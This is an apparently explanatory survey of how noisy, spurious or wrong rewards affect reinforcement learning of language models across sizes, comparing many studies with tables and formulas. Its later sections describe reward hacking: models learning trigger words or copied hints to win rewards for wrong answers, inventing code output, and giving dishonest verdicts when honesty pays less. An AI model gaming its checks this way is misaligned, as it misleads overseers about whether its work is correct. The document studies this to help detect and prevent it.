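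Mao and colleagues repeated the arithmetic experiment on four checkpoints each of OLMo-3-7B and SmolLM2-1.7B, with two runs per checkpoint for correct rewards and eight for coin-flip rewards. At the end of OLMo-3's pretraining, correct rewards raised accuracy from 15.5% to over 90%, while coin flips lowered it to an average of 8.3%. Late in mid-training, coin flips raised accuracy from 30.0% to an average of 47.7%, and four of the eight runs gained more than ten points. The gain from coin flips therefore appeared later than in OLMo-2, where it was already large after 5 billion tokens of mid-training.

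SmolLM2 never reached this stage. At its last tested checkpoint, correct rewards raised accuracy from 3% to 54% and 78%, while no coin-flip run finished above 7.5%. OLMo-2-7B, which has more than four times as many parameters, responded in almost the same way at the end of pretraining, so SmolLM2's result does not show that a 1.7B model is too small to benefit from coin flips. Attributing the difference to capacity would require comparing models of different sizes at equivalent stages of training.

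### Predicting the response from pass@k

Most developers don't release dozens of checkpoints, so a measure that predicts how a model will respond to spurious rewards before training would be useful. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, propose pass@k. They argue that spurious rewards help when a model already has a high pass@k on a task, a condition they call strong model-task alignment.

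They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DAPO on maths problems or logic puzzles, then tested them on 11 benchmarks. The table shows eight of the 22 combinations:

| Model and task | Alignment | Starting accuracy | Correct rewards, change in points | Random rewards, change in points | Incorrect labels, change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, MATH-500 | strong | 40.8% | +30.2 | +16.7 | +16.2 |
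| Qwen, Operation | strong | 27.2% | +55.2 | +26.4 | +33.6 |
| Qwen, Counterfactual | strong | 17.2% | +62.4 | +13.6 | −4.4 |
| Qwen, SynLogic | weak | 1.5% | +41.1 | +8.7 | −1.5 |
| Qwen, BBH | weak | 45.2% | +17.5 | −12.5 | −14.9 |
| Llama, MATH-500 | weak | 32.5% | +6.1 | −5.7 | −6.1 |
| Llama, Operation | strong | 60.4% | +15.6 | +8.8 | +9.6 |
| Llama, Counterfactual | strong | 86.4% | +2.4 | +0.8 | −3.2 |

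Operation and Counterfactual are parts of KOR-Bench, a reasoning benchmark designed to depend little on prior knowledge. When Wu, Wang and colleagues showed the models 40%, 60% or 80% of an Operation question, neither model completed it word for word. Both still improved on Operation when trained with random rewards or incorrect labels. This is good evidence that spurious rewards can raise scores without contamination, even if contamination explains much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500.

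The prediction works less well elsewhere. Incorrect labels lowered both models' accuracy on Counterfactual despite strong alignment, and random rewards improved Qwen on SynLogic despite weak alignment. Single-attempt accuracy wouldn't predict the results either. Qwen started higher on BBH, a set of multi-step reasoning tasks, than on Operation, yet it lost accuracy on BBH. The results table gives only one score per combination, with no spread between seeds. Given the variation Mao and colleagues found, some of the smaller gains and losses may be due to chance.

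The gains on Operation probably came from the models using their existing abilities better. Entropy minimisation trains a model to be more certain, without any external reward. It raised accuracy on Operation by 40.0 points for Qwen and 13.2 for Llama, more than random rewards did.

Wrong rewards can also do considerable harm when alignment is strong. Correct rewards produced higher accuracy than random rewards in all 22 combinations. Qwen finished 48.8 points lower with random rewards than with correct ones on Counterfactual, where its alignment was strong, and 30.0 points lower on BBH, where its alignment was weak.

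### Changing the starting probability directly

A more direct test changes how often a model produces the right answer before reinforcement learning begins. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, did this with a task in which the model must write a particular line from a film. They fine-tuned some copies to produce the line more often, then rewarded the models only when they wrote it:

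| Model | Original model, before and after training | Copy with raised starting probability, before and after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% → 0.71% | 7.96% → 92.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% → 10.0% | 14.04% → 98.7% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% → 99.9% | 28.75% → 99.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% → 0% | 42.8% → 100% |

The largest original model learned nothing because it never produced the line, while the smallest model learned it well once fine-tuning had raised its starting probability to 8%. Separate copies of all four models, fine-tuned not to produce the line, stayed at 0%. The rewards were correct, so the experiment doesn't measure robustness to wrong ones, but it shows that a difference in starting probability can look like a difference in capacity. For example, someone who compared only the two original Qwen2 models would see the 7B model succeed and the 1.5B model fail.

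### Narrow and broad training prompts

Clay and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and OLMo 3 with rewards drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, on either 100 maths prompts or 10,000 broader ones. The broader prompts for Qwen came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, while those for OLMo 3 were an even mixture of maths, code and instruction following.

With the narrow prompts, Qwen's accuracy rose on the MATH and AMC benchmarks, as in Shao and colleagues' experiments. With the broad prompts, its accuracy barely improved on MATH and fell on AMC, and its entropy jumped at the first step and stayed high. OLMo 3, starting from a version already fine-tuned on example answers, did much worse than Qwen on the broad prompts. Around step 400, its entropy rose sharply and its scores collapsed on tests of maths, general knowledge and instruction following. Entropy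 rose sooner in the original base model and later in a version with further preference training, so fine-tuning before reinforcement learning seems to delay the damage.

OLMo 3's entropy on the 100 maths prompts fell slightly, and the damage was mostly confined to maths. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, dropped from 86% to about 32%, while general knowledge fell from about 65% to 62% and instruction following from about 79% to 77%.

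The narrow and broad sets differ in size as well as subject, so repeated training on a few prompts could explain some of the contrast. This seems less likely for Qwen, because Shao and colleagues obtained large gains using the DeepScaleR collection rather than just 100 of its problems. There was no comparable run for OLMo 3 on thousands of maths prompts.

Clay and colleagues attribute the opposite results on narrow prompts to random rewards strengthening a model's existing tendencies, which helps if those tendencies are good. But a model that solves 86% of GSM8K already has good tendencies on that benchmark. It may have been less accurate on the training problems, so training could have strengthened bad habits that then spread to easier problems.

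### Where the results conflict

All three studies found that models of similar size can respond in opposite ways to random rewards, but they disagree about why. Wu, Wang and colleagues point to proficiency at the task, but OLMo 3 started at 86% and still collapsed, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. Clay and colleagues argue that gains require a narrow set of prompts in a subject the model is already biased towards, yet Mao and colleagues obtained gains from unrelated questions and even random tokens. The maths instruction in those prompts may have kept the training narrow enough for gains.

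The two OLMo-3 results may conflict less than they seem to. Mao and colleagues started from a late mid-training checkpoint that scored 30%, and correct rewards raised it to 100%. Clay and colleagues started from a fine-tuned version that already scored 86%, so its score could rise by at most 14 points but could fall much further. Random rewards may raise accuracy mainly when a model scores far below what it can already do, for example because it presents its answers badly.

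Such a gap isn't enough for coin-flip rewards to produce a large gain, however. At the end of pretraining, OLMo-2-7B could have gained 39 points on arithmetic by stopping after its first answer, but training it with coin-flip rewards raised its score by only 4.3 points.

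## Random errors at a controlled rate in models of different sizes

Real checkers are usually right far more often than they are wrong, unlike a coin-flip reward, which doesn't depend on the answer. To study the effect of checker errors, researchers reverse a known share of a reliable checker's verdicts and train a model on the altered set. They can then measure the harm directly by comparing that model with the same model trained on the original verdicts.

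In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) introduced random errors by reversing the rewards for a chosen share of maths questions. With 40% of the questions reversed, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the questions were reversed.

The theory of J doesn't explain this contrast between two models of nearly equal size. Qwen learned with 40% of the questions reversed, which leaves an average J of 0.2. Llama failed with only 30% reversed, which leaves an average J of 0.4, a signal twice as strong. El Mansouri and colleagues also found that the accuracy lost to noisy rewards varied strongly from model to model.

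### Reversing whole groups and single answers

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, asked whether it matters how the errors are spread within a group of answers. They trained models on 374 MBPP programming problems, with 16 answers per problem and three unit tests per answer. The reward was the share of tests passed. They mainly measured the average reward on 90 other problems, scored with the real test results.

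They reversed 10% of the test results in four different ways. At one extreme, each result had its own 10% chance of reversal. At the other, they used a single draw to decide whether to reverse every result for all 16 answers. They made new draws each time a problem came up.

| What each random draw reverses | Qwen3 8B, final score (seeds) | GLM4 9B, final score (seeds) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (correct rewards) | 0.884 (4) | 0.884 (3) |
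| All tests on all 16 answers | 0.883 (6) | 0.895 (3) |
| One test on all 16 answers | 0.881 (2) | 0.869 (1) |
| All tests on one answer | 0.863 (2) | 0.835 (1) |
| One test on one answer | 0.852 (2) | 0.864 (1) |

All four kinds of error have J = 0.8, but the ones that affect single answers did more harm in both models. Most of these settings were run with only one or two seeds, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

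The way GRPO calculates advantages suggests a reason. Reversing a whole group turns each reward r into 1 − r, which reverses the sign of every advantage and leaves its size unchanged. If this happens with probability p, the expected advantage is

$$(1-p)A - pA = (1-2p)A$$

At p = 0.1, the model gets 80% of the correct training signal on average. When all 16 answers pass every test, reversing the whole group's rewards does no damage because they are still equal.

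Reversing the rewards of individual answers can create differences between answers that deserve the same reward. If all 16 answers are right and each has a 10% chance of reversal, the checker rejects at least one of them 81% of the time. A lone rejected answer gets an advantage of about −3.8. The effects of these errors average out, but they add a lot of random variation to the updates, especially late in training, when the model solves most problems every time. The useful part of the update is also weaker. For a model with 90% accuracy and an all-or-nothing reward, El Mansouri and colleagues' formula gives 62% of the strength it would have without errors, compared with 80% for whole-group reversals.

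### Raising the error rate

Plesner and colleagues ran their most thorough test on Qwen3 8B with whole-group reversals. The scores below are averages of two evaluations near the end of training, which avoids picking each run's best moment:

| Groups reversed | J | Seeds | Score | Change from correct rewards, in points | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1.0 | 4 | 0.890 | – | – |
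| 10% | 0.8 | 6 | 0.884 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 4 | 0.884 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 4 | 0.870 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 4 | 0.806 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |
| 50% | 0 | 4 | 0.355 | −53.5 | −107.3 to +0.3 |

The losses are small up to an error rate of 30% and then grow quickly. At 50%, the standard deviation between seeds was 34 points, so the interval extends beyond the range of possible scores. The intervals at 10% and 20% are consistent with a loss of about three points, and Plesner and colleagues don't claim that any particular error rate is safe.

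The training set-up probably made the model look more tolerant of reward errors than it otherwise would have. An answer without a code block got a penalty of −0.25, which the experiment never reversed. Qwen3 8B started at only 0.487, partly because it often reached its token limit before finishing an answer. Some of its 40-point gain may therefore come from learning to finish within the limit and present its code properly, which it would have learned from the penalty at any noise level.

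Noise reduced accuracy on a single attempt more than it reduced the range of problems the model could solve. With 40% of groups reversed, the best pass@1 was 75.6%, compared with 81.4% with correct rewards, but pass@16 was 89.4% in both cases. Each figure comes from two seeds.

A further experiment varied the false-positive and false-negative rates separately, with one run for nearly every combination. It can't show which kind of error does more harm, because swapping the two rates leaves the training signal practically unchanged. For each group of answers, one random draw decided whether the whole group got false positives, and another decided whether it got false negatives. If only one of the two occurred, every tested answer in the group got the same reward, so the model learned nothing about correctness from that group.

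Because of this flaw, pairs of runs with swapped rates show how much results vary by chance. The best score was 0.860 with 50% false negatives and 15% false positives, and 0.886 with the rates swapped. This 2.6-point gap is larger than the average loss from reversing 30% of the groups.

Plesner and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B. Even with correct rewards, its score fell from a peak of 0.658 to 0.505 during training. With 10% of groups reversed, one run finished at 0.542. Since a Llama model can deteriorate without any added errors, the Llama collapse in Lv and colleagues' experiment may partly reflect unstable training. On graduate-level science questions, Qwen3 8B peaked at 0.600 with correct rewards and 0.603 with 30% of groups reversed, but each figure comes from a single run.

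### Qwen3 4B against Qwen3 8B

The Qwen3 runs included two model sizes, 4B and 8B, trained with the same kind of error. With 5% of groups reversed, both models came close to their scores with correct rewards. With 40% reversed, the 4B model peaked at 0.804 and the 8B model at only 0.769, so the smaller model looked more robust.

Plesner and colleagues later added more seeds for the 8B model, which raised its average peak to about 0.817, above the 4B model's. They had no matching set of extra runs for the 4B model, and some runs had more chances than others to record a high peak. They draw no conclusion about which size is more robust.

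The reversal isn't surprising, because the 8B model's peaks had a standard deviation of 3.5 points across runs at this error rate, the same as the original gap between the two models. A model with a higher final score also wasn't necessarily harmed less by the errors.

### Wrong labels that stay wrong

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) object that the resampled errors in Lv and colleagues' experiment are a poor model of a rule-based checker, which gives the same answer the same verdict every time. They studied wrong answer keys instead, using the labels that Shao and colleagues had built from Qwen2.5-Math-7B's mistakes.

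Zhu and Kang first checked whether those labels were really wrong. Eight of the first 20 they examined were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but the original key listed only one, and in other cases the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent form. They then used GPT-5 Pro to list all valid answers to each problem, and used a symbolic checker and GPT-5 to compare the labels with those lists. They removed 16.4% of the labels as correct or possibly correct, leaving 12,769 problems. In a final sample of 100, they found no mistakes by the GPT-5 judge.

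They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on this cleaned set with GRPO. Compared with training on correct labels, training on entirely wrong ones lowered accuracy by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC. When they mixed correct and wrong labels, accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong ones rose. The average drop was 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels and 9.8 points with 100%. They don't give the number of training seeds, so a drop as small as 1.5 points could be chance, though the steady decline makes chance a less likely explanation for the overall trend.

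Shao and colleagues found a gap of only 5.0 points on MATH-500 between training on correct and incorrect labels. Zhu and Kang attribute the small gap to unnoticed correct labels in the incorrect set. This is plausible, but their training also differed from that of Shao and colleagues. For example, Zhu and Kang made one update per batch of rollouts, so clipping had no effect.

The model trained on wrong labels still beat the original model on a single attempt, but with more attempts it fell behind by up to 6.1 points. Rewarding any answer in a box worked at least as well as rewarding the wrong labels. This supports the view that Shao and colleagues' gains from incorrect labels came largely from better presentation.

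The wrong labels were the model's own frequent mistakes, so it matched them easily. Its average reward during training was 149% higher than with correct labels. Unrelated labels did more damage. When Zhu and Kang replaced the answers with random ones, such as an integer between 1 and 1,000, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the original model's. The drop may occur because a rare accidental match gets a very large advantage.

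### Human errors and models above 30B

Zhu and Kang also studied much larger models. They took 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset of questions about databases paired with SQL queries, and found errors in 372 of them, or 62%. One person corrected each faulty example and another checked the correction. Zhu and Kang then trained five models on the original and corrected sets: Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 685 billion parameters.

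The models trained on the original set scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower on a separately corrected test, so wrong labels can hurt even models with 32B or more parameters. The experiment doesn't show whether the drop shrinks or grows with model size, because the five models come from four families and differ in much besides their parameter counts.

### Correcting for known error rates

Someone who knows a checker's error rates can try to undo their effect. Cai and colleagues replace the observed reward r with

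$$\hat r = \frac{r - f_+}{1 - f_+ - f_-}$$

which equals the true reward on average. In ordinary GRPO this would change nothing, because subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation cancels the correction. They therefore use the corrected reward without dividing by the group's standard deviation. A second method needs only the false-negative rate. It weights each rewarded answer by $f_-$ and each unrewarded one by $f_- - 1$, which makes the expected update J times the correct one.

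Cai and colleagues tested both methods on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with errors that depended on how the model wrote its answer. The checker accepted 20% of wrong answers. It rejected 5% of right answers in a standard format and 45% of right answers in a risky format, such as a decimal. It always gave the same verdict on the same answer to the same problem.

Without correction, average accuracy on six maths benchmarks fell from 20.3% before training to 17.6%. J was 0.75 for the standard format and 0.35 for the risky one, so the simple theory predicts an improvement for both. Accuracy rose to 31.2% with one correction and 31.9% with the other. Both corrected runs used the same faulty verdicts as the uncorrected run, so the verdicts must still have contained enough information to learn from. The damage probably came from how GRPO turned them into advantages.

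Zhu and Kang got a much less encouraging result. With half the labels wrong, the second method didn't consistently beat ordinary GRPO, even when they gave it the true error rate, which doesn't show which labels are wrong. It didn't reliably help with the SQL errors either.

### Errors from language-model judges

Cai and colleagues also trained four models with real checkers, which provides a comparison of two sizes from the same family. The table shows average accuracy on the six benchmarks when the rewards came from a rule-based checker and when they came from a language-model judge:

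| Model | Before training | Rule-based checker | Language-model judge | Difference, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% | −4.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% | −1.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% | −7.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% | −11.5 |

Within the Qwen2.5-Math family, the larger model lost more than twice as many points as the smaller one when the judge replaced the rule-based checker. This was partly because the checker had improved the larger model more, by 15.9 points compared with 11.3, but the larger model also kept a smaller share of its improvement, 28% compared with 59%. This is evidence against the idea that larger models always withstand errors better.

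The comparison isn't a clean test of size because the judge marked each model's own answers, so its error rates may have differed between the two models. The averages cover five seeds, but Cai and colleagues list the seeds among their evaluation settings, so they may not represent separate training runs.

A judge's quality can greatly affect training even when the trained model stays the same. Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with two judges that predicted whether its programs would pass their tests. With a 30B judge, the model finished at 0.869, close to its result with real tests. With a 4B judge, it peaked early and finished at 0.652, while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. Both judges recognised over 90% of passing results, but the 4B judge's approvals were more often wrong. Each judge was used in only one training run.

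### Losses outside the training task

Wrong rewards can also damage abilities that the training never tests. Cai and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on maths with 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, then gave it four multiple-choice tests on other subjects:

| Test | Before training | After correct rewards | After noisy rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU (academic and professional knowledge) | 60.7% | 61.1% | 50.0% |
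| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 73.9% | 73.9% | 43.9% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 55.0% | 55.9% | 33.9% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 28.4% | 29.1% | 19.4% |

Correct rewards did no damage, so maths training alone can't explain the losses. On GPQA, which has four options per question, the model finally scored below the 25% expected from guessing. It may often have failed to give a readable answer, in which case the scores overstate how much knowledge it lost. Both corrections prevented nearly all the damage.

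These results cover a single 3B model. They don't show that small models are more vulnerable to this kind of loss than large ones.

### How "good enough" and "destructive" can both be right

The two titles refer to different kinds of errors, although they seem to contradict each other. In Plesner and colleagues' main experiment, the model saw each problem about 33 times, and a new random draw each time determined whether the verdicts were reversed. If 20% of groups are reversed, the model receives the correct verdicts on a problem about four times out of five. In Zhu and Kang's experiment, the model went through the problems three times, and a wrong label stayed wrong each time.

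The measured losses also overlap at low error rates. The 1.5-point loss that Zhu and Kang found with 10% wrong labels is well within Plesner and colleagues' interval for 10% reversed groups. "Destructive" mainly describes results with far more errors, including the 9-point loss on MATH-500 when every label was wrong.

At a 50% error rate, resampled errors are more harmful than wrong labels. Reversing half of the groups at random leaves no useful signal about correctness on any problem, and Qwen3 8B lost most of its accuracy. When half of the labels are wrong, the model still learns from the correct half, and what it learns can carry over to new problems. Zhu and Kang's models lost three to eight points in that case.

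The two teams also judge success differently. A model that gains 40 points when it could have gained 42 has learned well, so its checker was good enough to train with. A developer who wants the best possible model may still care about the two lost points, and would care much more about losing nine.

### Results by model size

The next table lists the main results in order of model size. For Cai and colleagues, the loss is relative to the rule-based checker, which makes some mistakes. A negative loss means the model did better with errors.

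| Size | Model and study | Errors | Seeds with errors | Loss, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math, Cai and colleagues | language-model judge | 5 | 4.6 |
| 3B | Llama-3.2, Cai and colleagues | language-model judge | 5 | 7.2 |
| 3B | Qwen2.5, Rad and colleagues | 20% false positives, 10% false negatives | 5 | 2.2 |
| 4B | Qwen3, Plesner and colleagues | 5% of groups reversed | – | close to 0 |
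| 7B | Qwen2.5, Lv and colleagues | 40% of questions reversed | – | 3.8 |
| 7B | Qwen2.5-Math, Cai and colleagues | language-model judge | 5 | 11.5 |
| 7B | Qwen2.5-Math, Zhu and Kang | 10% wrong labels | – | 1.5 |
| 7B | Qwen2.5-Math, Zhu and Kang | 100% wrong labels | – | 9.8 |
| 8B | Llama-3.1, Lv and colleagues | 30% of questions reversed | – | collapse |
| 8B | Llama-3.1, Plesner and colleagues | 10% of groups reversed | 1 | −3.7 |
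| 8B | Qwen3, Plesner and colleagues | 20% of groups reversed | 4 | 0.6 |
| 8B | Qwen3, Plesner and colleagues | 40% of groups reversed | 4 | 8.4 |
| 9B | GLM4, Plesner and colleagues | 10% of groups reversed | 3 | −1.1 |
| 32B to 685B | five models, Zhu and Kang | 62% faulty SQL examples | – | 5.7 to 12.1 |

The type and rate of error change from row to row, so the last column can't be read as a trend in model size. Results for the 7B and 8B models alone range from a small gain to a collapse. All the results with randomly reversed verdicts come from models of 3B to 9B, and the only results above 9B involve human errors in a different task.

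## Wrong answers that the model learns to produce for reward

A checker's error rate stays the same throughout training if its errors are random, but it can rise if they depend on something the model writes. Suppose a checker accepts any answer that contains a certain word, and 1% of the model's answers contain it. Each reward for such an answer makes the model more likely to use the word, so more answers in the next batch contain it and the checker makes more mistakes.

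As a test for the word, this checker is never wrong. On a problem the model can't solve, Rad and colleagues' equation for learning under a perfect checker therefore also describes how the word spreads. If h is the share of answers that contain it,

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = \eta\,\big(h(1-h)\big)^{3/2}$$

By this equation, a word that initially appears in 1% of answers takes about 3.7 times as long to reach half of them as a word that initially appears in 10%. One that initially appears in 0.1% takes about 12 times as long. These figures assume very large groups, and in a real run the model may never write a rare word.

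### Triggers in an arithmetic task

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, a team based at ETH Zurich planted errors of this kind in an otherwise perfect checker. The models had to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Each of the 500 training steps used 64 new problems with four rollouts each. The table shows pass@1 on 500 further problems:

| Checker | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
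| --- | --- | --- |
| (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Makes no errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that contain a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
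| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The models easily learned to avoid the formula marker, so those false negatives did little lasting damage. When the trigger word "Certainly" earned a reward, the models began their answers with it and mostly still did the sum properly. Soon nearly every answer contained the word and earned a reward, so the groups produced no more updates and accuracy stopped rising. Accepting approximate answers stalled training in the same way. But when the trigger word was "python", the models wrote code they couldn't run and invented its output. One model answered −33.054 to the sum above, whose correct answer is 79.637. Repeating the main experiments with three seeds gave the same pattern.

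To explain the contrast, the team measured each trigger's conditional advantage. This is the average advantage that a perfect checker would give to the answers containing the trigger:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of answers that contain trigger $t$, and $A^*$ is the advantage under a perfect checker. If one of four answers is right, it gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. If a trigger appears in the right answer and one wrong answer, its conditional advantage is +0.58. If it appears only in wrong answers, its conditional advantage is −0.58.

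The same word can have a different conditional advantage in another model or on another task. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, was much more accurate on MATH-500 when it wrote Python than when it didn't. Rewarding "python" might therefore make that model's accuracy level off instead of collapse.

The team then trained OLMo3-7B about 60 times, each time rewarding a different sequence of three tokens. All the sequences appeared in 5% to 15% of the original model's answers. Four of the runs show the main outcomes:

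| Rewarded phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy | What the model learned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% | to use the phrase when adding |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% | to use the phrase in its first step |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% | to solve the sum without the phrase |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% | to repeat the prompt instead of answering |

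Gupta and Joshi summarise this result by saying that the loss of accuracy follows the conditional advantage multiplied by the initial frequency, but the four runs don't fit that rule. The products for the last two phrases are −0.008 and −0.017, and accuracy ended at 89% and 2% respectively. The first two phrases have positive products, yet accuracy ended between those two figures. The team's own account works better because it treats the two factors separately. A common trigger phrase causes collapse if its conditional advantage is negative and a plateau if it is positive. A rarer one with a negative conditional advantage tends to die out. But "rare" here still means about one answer in 20, and each phrase had only one run.

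### When reward rises while correctness falls

These results suggest that model size has two opposite effects. A larger model may produce a trigger more often at the start, for instance because it can write the required code. That would agree with earlier findings that more capable agents exploit flawed rewards more. But a larger model may also answer correctly more often, and correct answers earn the reward without the trigger.

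Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, combine both effects in one quantity, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. They call it the hacked share, q. If the checker accepts a share p of all answers and never rejects a right one, accuracy is p(1 − q). Suppose that during training p rises from 50% to 60% and q rises from 30% to 50%. The average reward has increased, but accuracy has fallen from 35% to 30%. For smooth training without random variation, Moya and colleagues prove that reward rises while accuracy falls over some stretch of training exactly when, at some moment,

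$$p\,\frac{dq}{dt} > (1-q)\,\frac{dp}{dt}$$

The left side is the accuracy lost as accepted answers shift towards wrong ones, and the right side is the accuracy gained because the checker accepts more answers overall.

They also derive when the hacked share grows. Let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the directions in which changing the model's parameters most quickly raises the log-probability of right answers, accepted wrong answers and rejected answers. The hacked share grows if and only if

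$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0$$

The first term is positive if learning to prefer right answers over rejected ones also favours accepted wrong answers over right ones, and negative if it works against the accepted wrong answers. The second term is never negative and grows with q, because accepted wrong answers contribute to each update in proportion to their share. So if the first term is negative, training can reduce a small hacked share but increase a large one.

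Moya and colleagues simulated a simple choice problem, varying only the initial share of hacked answers. When that share was 10%, reward and accuracy both rose. At 30%, accuracy rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

In this theory, a more accurate model could still be at greater risk, because the hacked share depends on how many accepted wrong answers a model gives relative to right ones. A small model that gives 18% right answers and 2% accepted wrong ones has a hacked share of 10%. A larger model that gives 60% right answers and 20% accepted wrong ones has a hacked share of 25%, even though it is more than three times as accurate.

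Even a small model can learn to exploit a simple flaw in a checker. Moya and colleagues trained Qwen2-0.5B to rewrite a string of digits according to given rules, using a checker that compared only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint whose last two digits were correct but which was otherwise wrong, so copying it earned the reward. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were right. Earlier fine-tuning had already taught the model to give accepted wrong answers as often as right ones, so it didn't have to discover the exploit.

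Moya and colleagues also prove that no one can detect this failure from the training record alone, because the prompts, answers, rewards and gradients would be exactly the same if every accepted answer were right. Detecting it takes outside information about correctness. When they audited a quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to adjust the updates, 95.2% of the answers to test prompts were right.

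### When honest answers pay better

The second possible effect of size, that a capable model doesn't need the error, depends on how much reward the error earns. In the main arithmetic experiments, an answer with the trigger always earned the maximum reward of 1. A model that solves 95% of the sums without the trigger can still raise its average reward by using it, so higher accuracy weakens the incentive but can't reverse it.

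The incentive to give wrong answers can reverse if the trigger earns a reward only some of the time. When "python" earned a wrong answer a reward 50% of the time, neither model exploited it, and training was close to normal. At 80%, training no longer ended in collapse. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy first fell, then began to recover after about step 100 and reached a moderate level. A model that can solve 85% of the sums earns more by trying to solve them at either rate, but only slightly more at 80%.

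The results of occasionally using a perfect checker fit the same arithmetic. When a perfect checker replaced the faulty one on every tenth step, wrong answers with the trigger still received an average reward of 0.9, and the model collapsed. With a perfect checker on every second step, the average fell to 0.5 and accuracy didn't collapse. In most cases the model kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

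Bottman and Oblomkov tested this break-even point directly. In one of their tasks, the model judges whether a Python function is correct. The verdict "correct" earns b without any check. The verdict "buggy" earns r, but only if the model also gives an input on which the function fails. If the model finds such an input with probability p, reporting a bug pays better than overlooking it when

$$\frac{p\,r}{b} > 1$$

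They compared runs above and below this threshold in seven settings, including two code models, a logic task and a maths task that allowed the answer "I don't know". No run above the threshold ended in collapse, which they define as giving the honest verdict at most 20% of the time. Some runs slightly below it also stayed honest.

Extra training can move a model past the threshold without changing its size. Bottman and Oblomkov raised a 3B model's success rate on the logic task from 66% to 77% by first rewarding only answers with valid proofs. All three runs of the improved model then stayed honest at a payoff where none of the original model's three runs had. The extra training also made the model's verdicts on other problems more settled, so the higher success rate may not be the only reason it stayed honest.

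Learning quickly can also help a model stay honest. Four runs on an easier version of the logic task started slightly below the threshold, at 0.95. Honesty fell at first but recovered to between 68% and 85% as the model's honest attempts succeeded more often. Four control runs rewarded honest verdicts at random, at the original success rate, so better attempts earned no extra reward, and honesty collapsed in all four. A larger model might have an advantage if it improves faster, but the experiments used models of about 1.5B to 4B parameters and didn't compare sizes within a family.

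### Gaps in real unit tests

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* examines errors that already exist in the MBPP tests, whereas the errors discussed so far were all planted. Its main comparison was preregistered, meaning the researcher fixed the design and criteria before collecting data. One set of runs rewarded programs that passed the original tests, and the other rewarded programs that passed the extra tests in MBPP+. The runs otherwise used the same 250 tasks, five seeds and 400 steps.

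Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct scored 0.20 points lower on the extra tests, across 292 held-out tasks, when trained with the original tests. The upper 95% confidence bound on the loss was 0.75 points, half the preregistered margin of 1.5. The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training, but this brought no measurable gain in ability.

Even the better run raised held-out accuracy by only about two points on average, so the bound doesn't rule out that the lenient tests reduced the model's improvement by about a third.

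Two more model families repeated the experiment:

| | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | Llama-3.2-1B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rewarded false positives that were real bugs | 47.57% | 45.37% | 62.78% |
| Groups with passing programs in which all of those were false positives | 11.9% | 13.7% | 13.9% |
| Correlation between a task's false-positive rates before and during training | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

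The first row comes from an audit of every rewarded program that failed the extra tests, 2,821 of them in the Qwen runs. Some of these programs weren't really wrong and failed for other reasons, such as extra tests that rejected correct code or used invalid inputs. Classifying the programs took considerable judgement, and the Qwen figure fell from 68.84% to 47.57% as the audit rules improved. The Llama figure is the least thoroughly audited.

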